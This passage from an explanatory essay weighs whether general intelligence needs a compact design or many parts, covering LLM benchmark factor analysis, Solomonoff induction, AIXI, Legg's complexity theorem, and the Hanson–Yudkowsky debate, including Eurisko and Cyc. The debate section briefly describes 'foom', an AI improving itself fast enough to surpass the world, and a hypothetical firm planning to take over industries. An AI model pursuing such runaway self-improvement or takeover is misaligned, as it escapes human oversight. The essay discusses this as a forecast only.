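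But most of that effect comes from the arithmetic. The general factor here is almost a plain average of the five scores, and a model that scores above its own average on some benchmarks must score below it on others. If the benchmarks have equal variation left after the general factor is removed, their remaining correlations must average exactly −0.25, whether or not any model specialises. The grouping into two pairs may be real, but a second factor based on it explains only 7 per cent of the variation and fails the shuffling test that the first factor passes.

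Larger samples confirm that a general factor exists. Krakauer cites a study of 591 models in which one factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75 per cent across 156 models and ten benchmarks. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study that found separate but correlated factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension, the largest factor, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

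That last figure suggests that much of the general factor comes from model size. Bigger models, which take more computing power to train, do better on most tests. A commenter on the LessWrong post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* likewise named raw computation as the one thing that might serve as a g for AI. This closely resembles Hanson's shared resource. It doesn't show that a single mechanism accounts for all of a model's abilities, because more computing power might improve a thousand separate mechanisms at once. A rich company could also hire a different team for each benchmark, and its models would lead on all of them.

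Nearly all of these models share a basic design and training method, which fits the compact-theory view. But we know they share these because engineers have published the designs, not because the scores correlate. Shared features can't explain why some models score higher than others.

### Separate abilities, averages and weak spots

A system can lack some abilities even if abilities are strongly correlated. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, including mathematics, reasoning, long-term memory and vision. They scored each ability from 0 to 100 per cent, and the average was 27 per cent for GPT-4 (2023) and 58 per cent for GPT-5 (2025).

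In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one ability offset a complete lack of another. GPT-5 scored zero at storing new long-term memories, which would cripple a person in most jobs. Fourati uses a family of averages that penalize unevenness to different degrees. For a system with scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean (the square root of 90 × 10) is 30, and the harmonic mean is 18. The final score averages over the whole range from the ordinary to the harmonic mean, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58 to 24 per cent and GPT-4's from 27 to 7 per cent.

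The principle is sensible, but the exact numbers depend heavily on what replaces a zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent. Substituting 1 per cent would have given about 40 per cent.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop fixed lists of abilities. They separate three assumptions behind calling a model intelligent: that it should do well across many tasks (generality), that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence (stability), and that a hidden trait called intelligence explains the results (realism). They keep only the first. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains a robot for all the sports. The second focuses on handball and badminton, so the robot fails at polo. The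 third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" that does not exist.

The example illustrates their position but isn't evidence for it, because they decided how each robot would turn out. They argue more convincingly that generality doesn't require a hidden trait. A system with Thomson's thousand abilities could do well on many tasks without any single general ability. They also argue that an average score isn't enough to measure generality, because two models with the same average may fail on very different problems. A model that solves every problem up to some level of difficulty is more predictable, and in their sense more general, than one with scattered successes.

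The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues and the proposal by Dhar and colleagues both concern what a system can do, so neither determines how many mechanisms it needs. One learning program might produce all ten required abilities, and good performance across every task might take thousands of specialized parts.

Current models' abilities are still very uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, finished research work without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), between 1 August and 18 October the agents succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users.

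A correlation does not depend on how hard each task is on average, so this gap is not evidence against a general factor. If every new model improved at both jobs in step, scores on the two would correlate perfectly even if one score were always far lower. OpenAI's other figures are consistent with such joint improvement. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so some of the rise may not come from greater ability.

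Psychologists have measured how people's abilities at different tasks go together, so a person's success at one task is a fair guide to their success at others. A machine may find the same tasks easy or hard in a different order, which matters when judging it by a human test. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that an odd failure at an easy task therefore doesn't show that an AI system lacks general intelligence, and that a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that it can do much else.

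## A proof that powerful predictors must be complex, and its limits

Brains and test scores are evidence about the intelligent systems that exist. Mathematicians have asked how simple any successful learner could be, and to make the question precise they usually study prediction. A learner sees the start of a sequence of 0s and 1s and must guess how it continues. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) show how to turn other learning tasks into prediction in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. For example, to test whether a program can recognise handwriting, one can write out a series of pictures, each followed by its label, end with a new picture, and ask the program what comes next.

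In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that takes a paragraph to state and can learn any pattern a computer can produce. But Shane Legg proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that very powerful predictors have to be complex. The two results are compatible because no computer can carry out Solomonoff's method.

### A vote among all programs

Solomonoff induction works like this:

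1. Find every program whose output begins with the digits seen so far.
2. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next, and of those that print 1 next. The two totals, scaled to add up to 1, are the predicted probabilities.

Suppose the data are 0101010101. A program that repeats 01 forever might be 20 bits long, and one that prints these ten digits and then only 1s might be 30. Both fit the data, but the shorter program gets 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the longer one. If these were the only two programs, the method would give a 99.9 per cent probability that the next digit is 0. If it turned out to be 1, the shorter program would be ruled out and only the longer one would remain.

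Rathmanner and Hutter trace the recipe to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the facts and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

The method learns fast. If some program of n bits produces the data, and the learner always guesses the digit with more weight behind it, it will make at most n mistakes. Under a standard rule about how to write programs, the weights of all the programs add up to at most 1. The guessed digit always has at least half the remaining weight behind it, so each wrong guess eliminates at least half of that weight, and after k mistakes at most 2^-k is left. The program that produces the data is never eliminated, and its weight is 2^-n, so k can't be larger than n. *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) describes a similar guarantee for data with a random element, in which the learner's total error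 is at most the number of bits needed to describe the process that produces the data.

Finding the programs that fit is difficult because they have to be run, and some will run forever without printing another digit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish, and the same obstacle arises here. Waiting longer improves the estimates, but nobody can tell how good they are. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that a rule for when to stop waiting doesn't solve the problem, because if a computer can follow the rule, the resulting predictor is an ordinary program and no longer learns every computable pattern.

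Marcus Hutter extended the method from prediction to action with a theoretical agent called AIXI, which receives observations and numerical rewards from its surroundings. For each action it could take, AIXI uses Solomonoff's weights to predict the observations and rewards that would follow, assuming that it also chooses well later. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can expect more reward than AIXI on average over all computable environments, with simpler ones counting exponentially more, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score on the measure of machine intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007.

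Hutter (2012) notes in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the definition of AIXI fits on one line. He grants that human intelligence may be messy, but argues that ideal rational behaviour has a simple formal definition. AIXI is good evidence for that theoretical claim, but it is no evidence that a short program could produce such behaviour, because AIXI relies on Solomonoff induction, which no program can carry out.

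*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) also describes a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of up to a fixed length that finish within a fixed time, and it does at least as well as any other agent with the same limits. But it has to check nearly all of these programs, and their number doubles with each bit added to the length limit, so even a modest limit makes the search infeasible. Much rougher approximations can run on existing computers. Hutter reports that one agent learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

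### No Free Lunch

The No Free Lunch theorems state that no learning method does better than guessing when its results are averaged over all possible problems, with every problem counting equally. This seems to rule out general learners.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. It leaves 4, 8 and 11 unchanged, and the task is to predict what it does to 0. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and the same number of them give each of the 19 possible answers. The observations alone don't favour any of these rules over the others. Most people would guess that the rule leaves every number unchanged, so that 0 stays 0, but the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, fits equally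 well and turns 0 into 9.

Experience with earlier problems doesn't help, because a predictor must also predict which problem comes next. Ebtekar and colleagues apply this to evolution. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of creatures with each possible set of responses. After three days, only those that responded correctly to three situations are alive. On the fourth day a new situation arises, and the survivors do no better than chance. Selection can improve on chance only if some sets of responses were more common than others in the original population. In nature they would have been, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

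This is close to Cosmides and Tooby's argument that general rules of inference can't cope with the number of possible hypotheses. People often cite the No Free Lunch theorems to argue that each subject needs its own methods. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, reject the theorems' assumption that all problems are equally likely. Under that assumption, after a thousand years of blue skies, tomorrow's sky is as likely to be green as blue. Nearly all possible problems have no pattern, for the same reason that hardly any record of coin flips can be shortened, and nobody expects a learner to do well on problems without a pattern.

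Lattimore and Hutter instead assign lower probabilities to problems with longer descriptions, as in Solomonoff induction. They prove that some method does better than guessing under this assumption, which favours structure in general rather than any one subject.

They admit that this result is "extremely weak", because it doesn't show how much better than guessing the method is. They also prove a stronger result, that a learner does well if it always picks the simplest rule consistent with its examples, provided the true rule is simple enough and the examples are varied. Suppose the task is to label the sixteen four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 by their first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight, all labelled 0, will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. This is very unlikely to happen if a coin toss decides whether it sees each number.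 But no computer can carry out this method either, because it requires finding the simplest rule.

The theorems do show that a learner needs some bias. Salamon and colleagues observe that if one kind of intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must have some regularity in common. Rathmanner and Hutter think it is clear that our world is "massively structured". But the theorems don't imply that the bias has to be long. A rule such as "prefer short programs" is much shorter than a set of notes on every subject.

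However, which programs are short depends on the programming language, and in an odd enough language the formula that turns 0 into 9 would be the simpler one. Sterkenburg considers this a serious weakness in the claim that Solomonoff induction justifies a preference for simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues reply that a learner should measure length given everything it already has access to, including existing languages and data. They prove that a rival can then do better only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. If a specialist starts with 1,000 bits of extra relevant knowledge, its advantage in error, also measured in bits, is at most about 1,000. So an ideal general learner can make up for knowledge it lacks by using more data, with limited extra error, but a real one may not manage this because the proof assumes unlimited computing.

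### The sequence that does the opposite

Perhaps a short program that real computers could run might come close to Solomonoff's method. Legg's theorem limits how close it could come.

In this theorem, a predictor is a program that reads any finite string of 0s and 1s and always returns a guess for the next digit. It can learn to predict a sequence if there is some point after which all its guesses are right. It may make any finite number of mistakes first, and nobody has to know when it has made the last one. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence or a predictor is its description length. Legg proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of about n or more.

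The proof takes four steps:

1. Take any predictor. Ask it for its first guess, before it has seen anything, and write down the other digit. Show it that digit, ask for its next guess, and again write down the opposite. Continue forever.
2. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it can't learn to predict it.
3. A program can produce the sequence by containing a copy of the predictor and an instruction to run it, write the opposite and repeat. The instruction has the same length, c bits, for every predictor. So the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor.
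4. If the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must be more complex than n. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be more than n − c.

If c were 200 bits, for example, a predictor that could learn every sequence of up to a million bits would itself need more than 999,800 bits.

A simple example is a predictor that guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, or 0 if the digits are tied.

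| Step | Digits so far | Guess | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 | 1 |

The sequence goes on as 101010 forever. A child could continue it, but this predictor will never get a single digit right.

A programmer could handle this case by adding a rule that if the digits have alternated from the start, the predictor should guess that they will go on alternating. The improved predictor learns 101010, but it fails on a sequence that begins 1100 and then alternates forever. Another rule would fix that, but each added rule makes the predictor longer, and there is always another sequence it fails on.

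Making the guesses random doesn't help much. The sequence can always continue with the digit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, so the predictor will do no better than chance. The theorem also applies to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards.

According to Sterkenburg, the philosopher Hilary Putnam had already used the trick of doing the opposite of each prediction in 1963, against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down the rules of inductive reasoning. Putnam showed that no computable method can detect every computable pattern. Legg's proof also shows how complex a predictor must be to learn all the patterns up to a given size. These arguments don't rule out Solomonoff's method, because no program can run it and so no program can write down the opposite of what it predicts.

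### What the extra bits contain

Legg also proved that a complexity only slightly above n is enough. His predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that go on printing digits forever. To guess the next digit, it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until h of them have printed that far. It then picks one of those h that agrees with the data so far and copies its next digit. Late in the sequence, only the programs that go on forever have printed that far, and the wrong ones no longer agree with the data. Writing down h takes about n bits, and the rest of the predictor is short. For n = 1,000, Legg's formula gives about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

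The long part of this predictor is a single number, h, that counts the programs that never stop producing output. It contains no facts about the world, and it isn't a set of mechanisms for different tasks. So although the theorem shows that powerful predictors must be complex, it doesn't specifically support the many-parts view. The amount of information isn't enormous either, since a million bits is 125 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. The difficulty is that no general method can compute h.

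Once n is large, nobody can even prove that a particular program learns every sequence of complexity up to n, although infinitely many programs do. Suppose a consistent set of axioms for mathematics allowed such a proof. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one, and print the predictor that the proof was about. The search program would need only the axioms, some code for checking proofs and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. For large n, it would be too short to produce a predictor as complex as Legg's theorem requires, so no such proof can exist. Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of n = 1,000, and 1,000 bits is the length of 125 characters of plain text.

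Legg concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. This follows for predictors with this particular guarantee, but it doesn't rule out useful proofs about powerful learners. The same paper proves that one short predictor learns an enormous class of sequences.

### Every sequence, or only most of the useful ones

The theorem applies only to predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, including the one built to defeat them. A simple predictor can still learn many sequences far more complex than itself. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that capable AI must be complicated and hard to interpret, though people sometimes cite it as proof.

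Suppose someone flips a coin a million times and repeats the record forever. The sequence has a complexity of about a million bits. A predictor that looks for repeating blocks can be very short, and it will learn this sequence once the block repeats. It gets the million bits from the data, so it doesn't need to contain them at the start.

Legg mentions that suitable predictors can learn much broader classes, such as all the primitive recursive sequences. A sequence is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repeats is fixed before they start. Such programs always finish, and the class includes nearly everything that people compute in practice. A computer can list all these programs in order. The predictor uses the first program on the list that matches the data so far, and moves to the next match whenever a guess is wrong. Eventually it reaches a program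 that never fails again. This one short predictor can therefore learn primitive recursive sequences of any complexity. The sequence that always does the opposite of the predictor's guesses is computable, but it can't be primitive recursive, because the predictor would then learn it.

AGI needs roughly the range of abilities that people have, and people fall far short of learning every sequence. A program of perhaps a thousand bits can print the binary digits of pi, starting from the millionth. Hardly anyone would recognise those digits or guess the next one better than chance. So if general intelligence required the predictive power the theorem describes, people would fail at a complexity of about a thousand bits. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann are right that there is "no hope" for an implementable algorithm that can learn any computable data, but a machine could lack that power and still do everything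 people can.

The predictor's complexity in the theorem includes its code and any knowledge it has before it sees data, but not what it later works out from the data. The theorem therefore sets no minimum size for a trained model. A trained model may well have to be large for a separate reason, which is that it holds a great many facts.

### Program length against computing time

The short predictors that learn so much are extremely slow. Legg describes one that can learn any sequence for which some program computes the nth digit within 2^n steps, for all but a finite number of early digits. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, keeps those that agree with the data, and uses the first of these in a fixed order to predict the next digit. After 100 digits, the next prediction takes about 6 × 10^60 steps. A supercomputer that performs a billion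 billion steps a second would need more than a trillion trillion times the age of the universe to make it.

At the other extreme, a predictor that already contains the right program can give each digit almost at once, but it must be long enough to hold that program. A learner that lacks some piece of knowledge may have to search for it, and each missing bit can double the search. This makes Cosmides and Tooby's argument for crib sheets more exact. A general learner can eventually succeed without built-in knowledge, but it may need some to do so in time.

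Legg notes that the theorem still holds if complexity takes computing time into account, because the sequence made by reversing each of a predictor's guesses takes hardly longer to compute than the guesses themselves. A predictor that can learn every sequence an n-bit program can produce in T steps per digit must therefore either be about n bits long or take about T steps or more per guess.

This condition is quite mild, since it only requires a short predictor to be about as slow as the slowest programs it learns from. The obvious way to build one, trying every program of up to n bits, takes about 2^n times as long, which for n = 1,000 is about 10^301 times as long. A practical short learner's running time would have to be somewhere between these two, and Legg's theorem doesn't settle whether such a learner is possible.

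*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for efficient prediction, which is that computers can feasibly estimate the length of the shortest program that produces a given string within a time limit. But anyone who could do that for every string could also break modern ciphers. A good cipher turns a short secret key into a long stream of digits that look like coin flips. The cipher and key together are a short description of the stream, while a record of real coin flips has no short description, so an estimate of description length would tell them apart. Most cryptographers believe that no fast method can tell them apart for every cipher, so they would also expect that no fast learner can predict everything that short, fast programs produce.

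### Whether the world contains the hard cases

Ciphers are deliberately designed to be hard to predict. A 256-bit key lets anyone compute the next digit almost instantly, which saves them from having to try up to 2^256 keys, unless the cipher has a flaw. But intelligent people can't read the messages without the key either, so this difficulty is no obstacle to AGI.

Opponents can produce hard cases too. Someone with a copy of a program that plays rock-paper-scissors could run it ahead of each round and always choose the winning move. The program can prevent this by choosing moves at random, which doesn't require it to be more complex than its opponent.

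Legg's theorem holds even with unlimited computing time, but the sequences that make it true in that case are much stranger. Legg proves that for any k there are single sequences that no predictor of less than about k bits can learn. The short predictor with the 2^n limit can't learn these, so the programs that produce them must keep exceeding the limit. By the 400th digit, the limit is about 10^120 steps, which the physicist Seth Lloyd estimates is roughly the most operations the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang. It is hard to see how anything in nature could generate such a sequence, unless physical processes can do things that no computer can imitate efficiently.

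Solomonoff's weights do not depend on how long a program runs, but Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior includes running time in its starting assumptions. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes it as giving a combined probability of only 1/n to all the data that take more than about n units of computing to produce. This makes the universal method computable, though still far from practical.

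Some natural processes may be hard to predict for another reason. Salamon and colleagues point to a theorem by Manuel Blum about the limits of speeding up computations, and to Stephen Wolfram's idea that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find out what they will do is to let them run. If so, no finite intelligence could gain insight into every system. But the rule behind an irreducible process may be very short. A learner could know that rule perfectly and still be unable to predict the outcome in time. Extra mechanisms or facts would not help, so these cases limit any mind, whether simple or complex.

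Most of what people need to learn seems to be easier than this. Someone who half understands a language can follow part of a conversation, whereas half of a cipher's key doesn't make any of the message readable. Partial knowledge of grammar, physics or other people's habits improves predictions, so a learner can advance in small steps without searching through every program. This difference probably explains much of why learning works at all, but Legg's theorem doesn't depend on it.

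A practical learner that imitates Solomonoff's method loses the method's guarantees. Ebtekar and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained neural networks to approximate the method on data from random programs with a time limit. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be close to the ideal on average and still do very badly on particular data. For a source with an n-bit description, the predictor's total error can grow almost as fast as 2^n in the worst case, compared with roughly n for the exact method. Each such source has a weight of only about 2^-n, so failing on it hardly affects the average.

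Sterkenburg argues that "approximating Solomonoff" is poor advice for engineers, because any learning program counts as an approximation if the programming language is chosen to suit it. Every program that a computer can run has a bias that suits some data and not others, so engineers would do better to find out what that bias is and where it works. Ebtekar and colleagues are more hopeful that the theory can explain why modern neural networks do well on new problems, but they call the evidence preliminary. Legg suggested limiting both the sequences and the predictors to realistic amounts of computing, and asking how quickly a predictor learns as well as whether it eventually succeeds, though this would make the mathematics much harder.

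## General design or accumulated knowledge: Cyc and AlphaGo Zero

Built-in knowledge can spare a learner a very long search, so anyone building an AI system has to decide how much effort to put into improving how it learns and how much into giving it knowledge. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, in person in 2011, and again in 2017, after the program AlphaGo Zero taught itself the board game Go. They called the general design of a thinking system its "architecture" and the specific knowledge and skills it holds its "content."

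They were arguing about "foom", a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so quickly that it surpasses the rest of the world within weeks. Foom is easier to imagine if ability depends mostly on a few ideas about architecture, because a single team could find them. If ability depends mostly on content, that team would have to gather more content than everyone else combined.

### Thousands of small insights or about ten large ones

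Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the posts, begins with Hanson's imaginary company UberTool. The company uses its tools to improve its tools and plans to keep the results to itself until it can take over most industries. Hanson thought the inventor Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better ones. Six years later the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing.

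Engelbart's team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. If a few key insights were enough, the team should have far outpaced everyone else. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped it much, because he thought tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

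Yudkowsky replied that the important difference was how much each improvement helps produce the next. A mouse makes documents easier to edit but doesn't make its inventor cleverer, whereas an AI system that improved its own design would become a better designer. Engelbart's failure, though good evidence about office tools, is much weaker evidence about minds.

By 2011 Hanson had a broader case, set out in *Debating Yudkowsky*. Studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so he expected improvements in it to be spread especially widely. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures were almost always rearrangements of old ones. Most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale, or when engineers combined many small contributions. IBM did the latter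 with Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that year.

Yudkowsky thought human-level AI was about ten deep insights away, and perhaps only one or two, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post that scored both men's predictions. Besides the general factor in test scores, he cited people's many systematic errors in reasoning, which suggest that a better design is possible. Hanson answered that every mind has to give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that it isn't clear how much these errors hurt people in ordinary decisions.

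Yudkowsky also cited the invention of science, which sped up progress in many fields at once. Hanson replied that science had required enough people communicating with one another, and no change in anyone's brain. He is right about the brain, but the example gives the many-parts view little support. The habit of testing ideas by experiment counts as content in this debate because people learn it, but it takes a few sentences to explain and applies to almost everything. So even if content matters more than architecture, the most valuable content could be short.

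### Why humans outstripped chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split about six or seven million years ago, and only the human branch went on to farm, write and visit the Moon. Yudkowsky attributes this to a better brain design. He argues that chimpanzees can't work as scientists even with all of human knowledge around them.

Hanson attributes it to culture. Language let humans pass on what they knew more precisely, and free hands and wide ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. Chimpanzees have some culture too, such as cracking nuts with stones, but Hanson thinks each generation can add to the last only once a species passes a threshold, below which it loses skills about as fast as it gains them. A modest difference in brains could then lead to enormously different results. He adds that with the first humans, the population the species could support began to grow faster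 rather than suddenly becoming much larger, as one would expect from a better way of spreading innovations.

In the 2011 debate, Hanson imagined a group of people with improved brains, alone in a forest with none of our accumulated knowledge. He thought the rest of us would still outcompete them. Something similar happened in 1861, when the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. They ate the same local fern as the Yandruwandha but did not prepare it properly, so it gave them little nourishment.

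The reverse case favours Yudkowsky. In the 1970s, researchers in New York taught sign language to Nim, a chimpanzee they had placed among people to be raised. He learned more than a hundred signs but never combined them into sentences as a small child does. People evidently need both a human brain, which Nim lacked, and local knowledge, which Burke and Wills lacked.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that research on human uniqueness points to several modest improvements in the brain rather than a clearly different architecture, and that evidence of important architectural differences between humans and other primates would influence his view. The evidence so far mostly supports him, since the human cortex looks like an enlarged primate cortex. But this also suggests that evolution didn't have to add many new mechanisms, which is a difficulty for both the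 many-parts view and Yudkowsky's emphasis on new insights.

Humans needed hundreds of thousands of years to build up their culture, but it now exists in writing. On Hanson's account, an AI system that could learn from those writings would start far above the threshold.

### Eurisko runs out of ideas

Hanson's favourite example in arguing for the importance of accumulated knowledge was Douglas Lenat, whose earlier work Yudkowsky also admired. In 1976 Lenat wrote AM, the Automated Mathematician, which began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for what to explore next. One rule was that if a concept has very few examples, a slightly more general version might be more interesting. AM reportedly rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

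AM then stopped making discoveries. Lenat estimated that each interesting discovery drew on about two dozen rules, and that each rule contributed to about two dozen discoveries. Because these numbers are equal, a program with 250 rules would make about 250 discoveries. When Lenat added rules, AM made a few more discoveries and stopped again.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could also invent and revise rules of thumb. In 1981 he entered it in a tournament of the science-fiction game Traveller, in which each player designs a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Most players brought about 20 huge ships. Eurisko had learned that the best choice was usually close to an extreme but not at it, and it brought 96 ships, 75 of which were slow, heavily armoured and covered in small weapons. In a typical round it lost 15 ships and destroyed 5. At that rate an opponent with 20 ships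 would have none left after four rounds, while Eurisko could last for six. Most opponents resigned early.

Eurisko won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the first win. He had checked the program every morning, deleted its bad rules and added better ones. Eventually Eurisko ran out of ideas too, because its supply of rules for inventing rules was also limited.

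Lenat concluded that people avoid getting stuck like this because they know so much about the world. For example, a doctor who knows something about war can think of surrounding an infection as a general surrounds an army. He argued that the more people know, the faster they can learn, so AI researchers should stop polishing architectures and give their programs common sense. Yudkowsky drew nearly the opposite lesson. He thought that Eurisko lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of a search, and that more facts would not supply it.

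Eurisko's failure doesn't show whether general intelligence depends more on a general design or on accumulated knowledge. The program had few facts and a weak way of learning, and either could be the reason it got stuck. Lenat spent the rest of his life on Cyc, a project to supply the missing facts.

### Thirty million assertions

In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand in a form that a computer could reason with. Lenat and several colleagues, including Minsky and McCarthy, had estimated that such a project would take 1,000 to 3,000 person-years.

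Cyc's staff wrote assertions in a logical notation, and a program called an inference engine combined them. An example of the simplest kind of inference comes from Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*. If every country has borders, and Andorra is a country, then Andorra has borders. Everyday conclusions take more. To work out that a garden chair is wet this morning, a system might need all of these:

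1. Uncovered things that are outdoors get wet when it rains.
2. A lawn is outdoors.
3. A thing that stands on a lawn is where the lawn is.
4. The chair stood uncovered on the lawn last night.
5. It rained last night.
6. Wet things stay wet for a few hours unless something dries them.

A person would mention only the fourth and fifth, and perhaps not even those. People rarely write down the rest because everyone knows it, and Cyc's staff had to think of it and enter it.

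Logic makes explicit some distinctions that English blurs. "Every Swede has a king" and "every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king, but not one mother. In logic, the first becomes "there is a king who is king of every Swede", and the second "for every Swede there is a mother". Most assertions hold only by default or in a certain context. For example, standing up to cheer is polite at a football match but not in a lecture. A system like Cyc therefore has to weigh arguments for and against a conclusion and withdraw it if new information undermines it.

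Lenat and Marcus explain that an inference engine runs much too slowly if its language can express everything that English can. Most such systems settle for a simpler language, but Cyc's engineers kept a more expressive one and developed ways to make it fast enough for practical use. The benefit is that a user can ask why Cyc reached a conclusion and trace every step back to the assertions behind it.

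Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions and took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to build, according to Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a history based on archival research. Lenat expected that once Cyc knew enough, it would begin to learn on its own by reading and running experiments. He repeatedly predicted that this was about to happen, but it never did.

The company behind Cyc has survived by selling fairly ordinary services, such as combining a customer's databases. Few researchers outside the company used the system. *Obituary for Cyc* treats it as a failure, while Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it "a magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's lukewarm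 reception may be due to its being closed and proprietary. Its defenders have a point about quality. A researcher quoted by Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, says that databases of facts much bigger than Cyc's are now common in industry, but none can express as wide a range of human thought.

Secrecy may explain why others ignored Cyc, but neither secrecy nor a lack of effort explains why Cyc didn't learn. The project took 2,000 person-years, which is in the middle of the original estimate.

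### Content, or only content written by hand

In 2008 Hanson admired Cyc for the size, breadth and integration of its knowledge. He thought Lenat's theory plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed the project without answering it. Hanson wrote that if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge. He also predicted that AI systems would be able to use Cyc's tidy database well before they could use ordinary human writing.

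Both predictions failed. The most capable systems learned from ordinary writing, without Cyc. By 2011 Hanson had conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast, and suggested that it might have too little content, or the wrong content or format.

Yudkowsky proposed a test to show that Cyc understood almost nothing: replace every English name in the system with a random string, and see what it can still do. "Andorra is a country" becomes something like "G17 is a G42". The inference still works, but no reader would be tempted to think that the system knows about mountains or passports. The test is a useful warning against reading too much into labels, but it doesn't quite identify what was wrong with Cyc. A language model also receives words as arbitrary numbers, and learns how to use them from the words that appear around them in text. Cyc's symbols were no more arbitrary, but they had far fewer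 connections between them, and people had to write each one.

Cyc's failure is therefore strong evidence against writing content by hand, and against the idea that a system with enough facts will start to learn well on its own. That idea was Lenat's main reason for the project, so the failure damages his theory as well as his method. It is only weak evidence against the importance of content, because a system with a good way to acquire knowledge could hold far more than 30 million assertions contain. Lenat and Marcus moved some way towards this view by proposing to combine language models with something like Cyc, so that the models would supply breadth and the logic would make the answers trustworthy.

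### Go from the rules alone

Go was a natural test of the value of human knowledge because people have played it for thousands of years and built up a large body of theory, including hundreds of standard corner sequences called joseki. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other.

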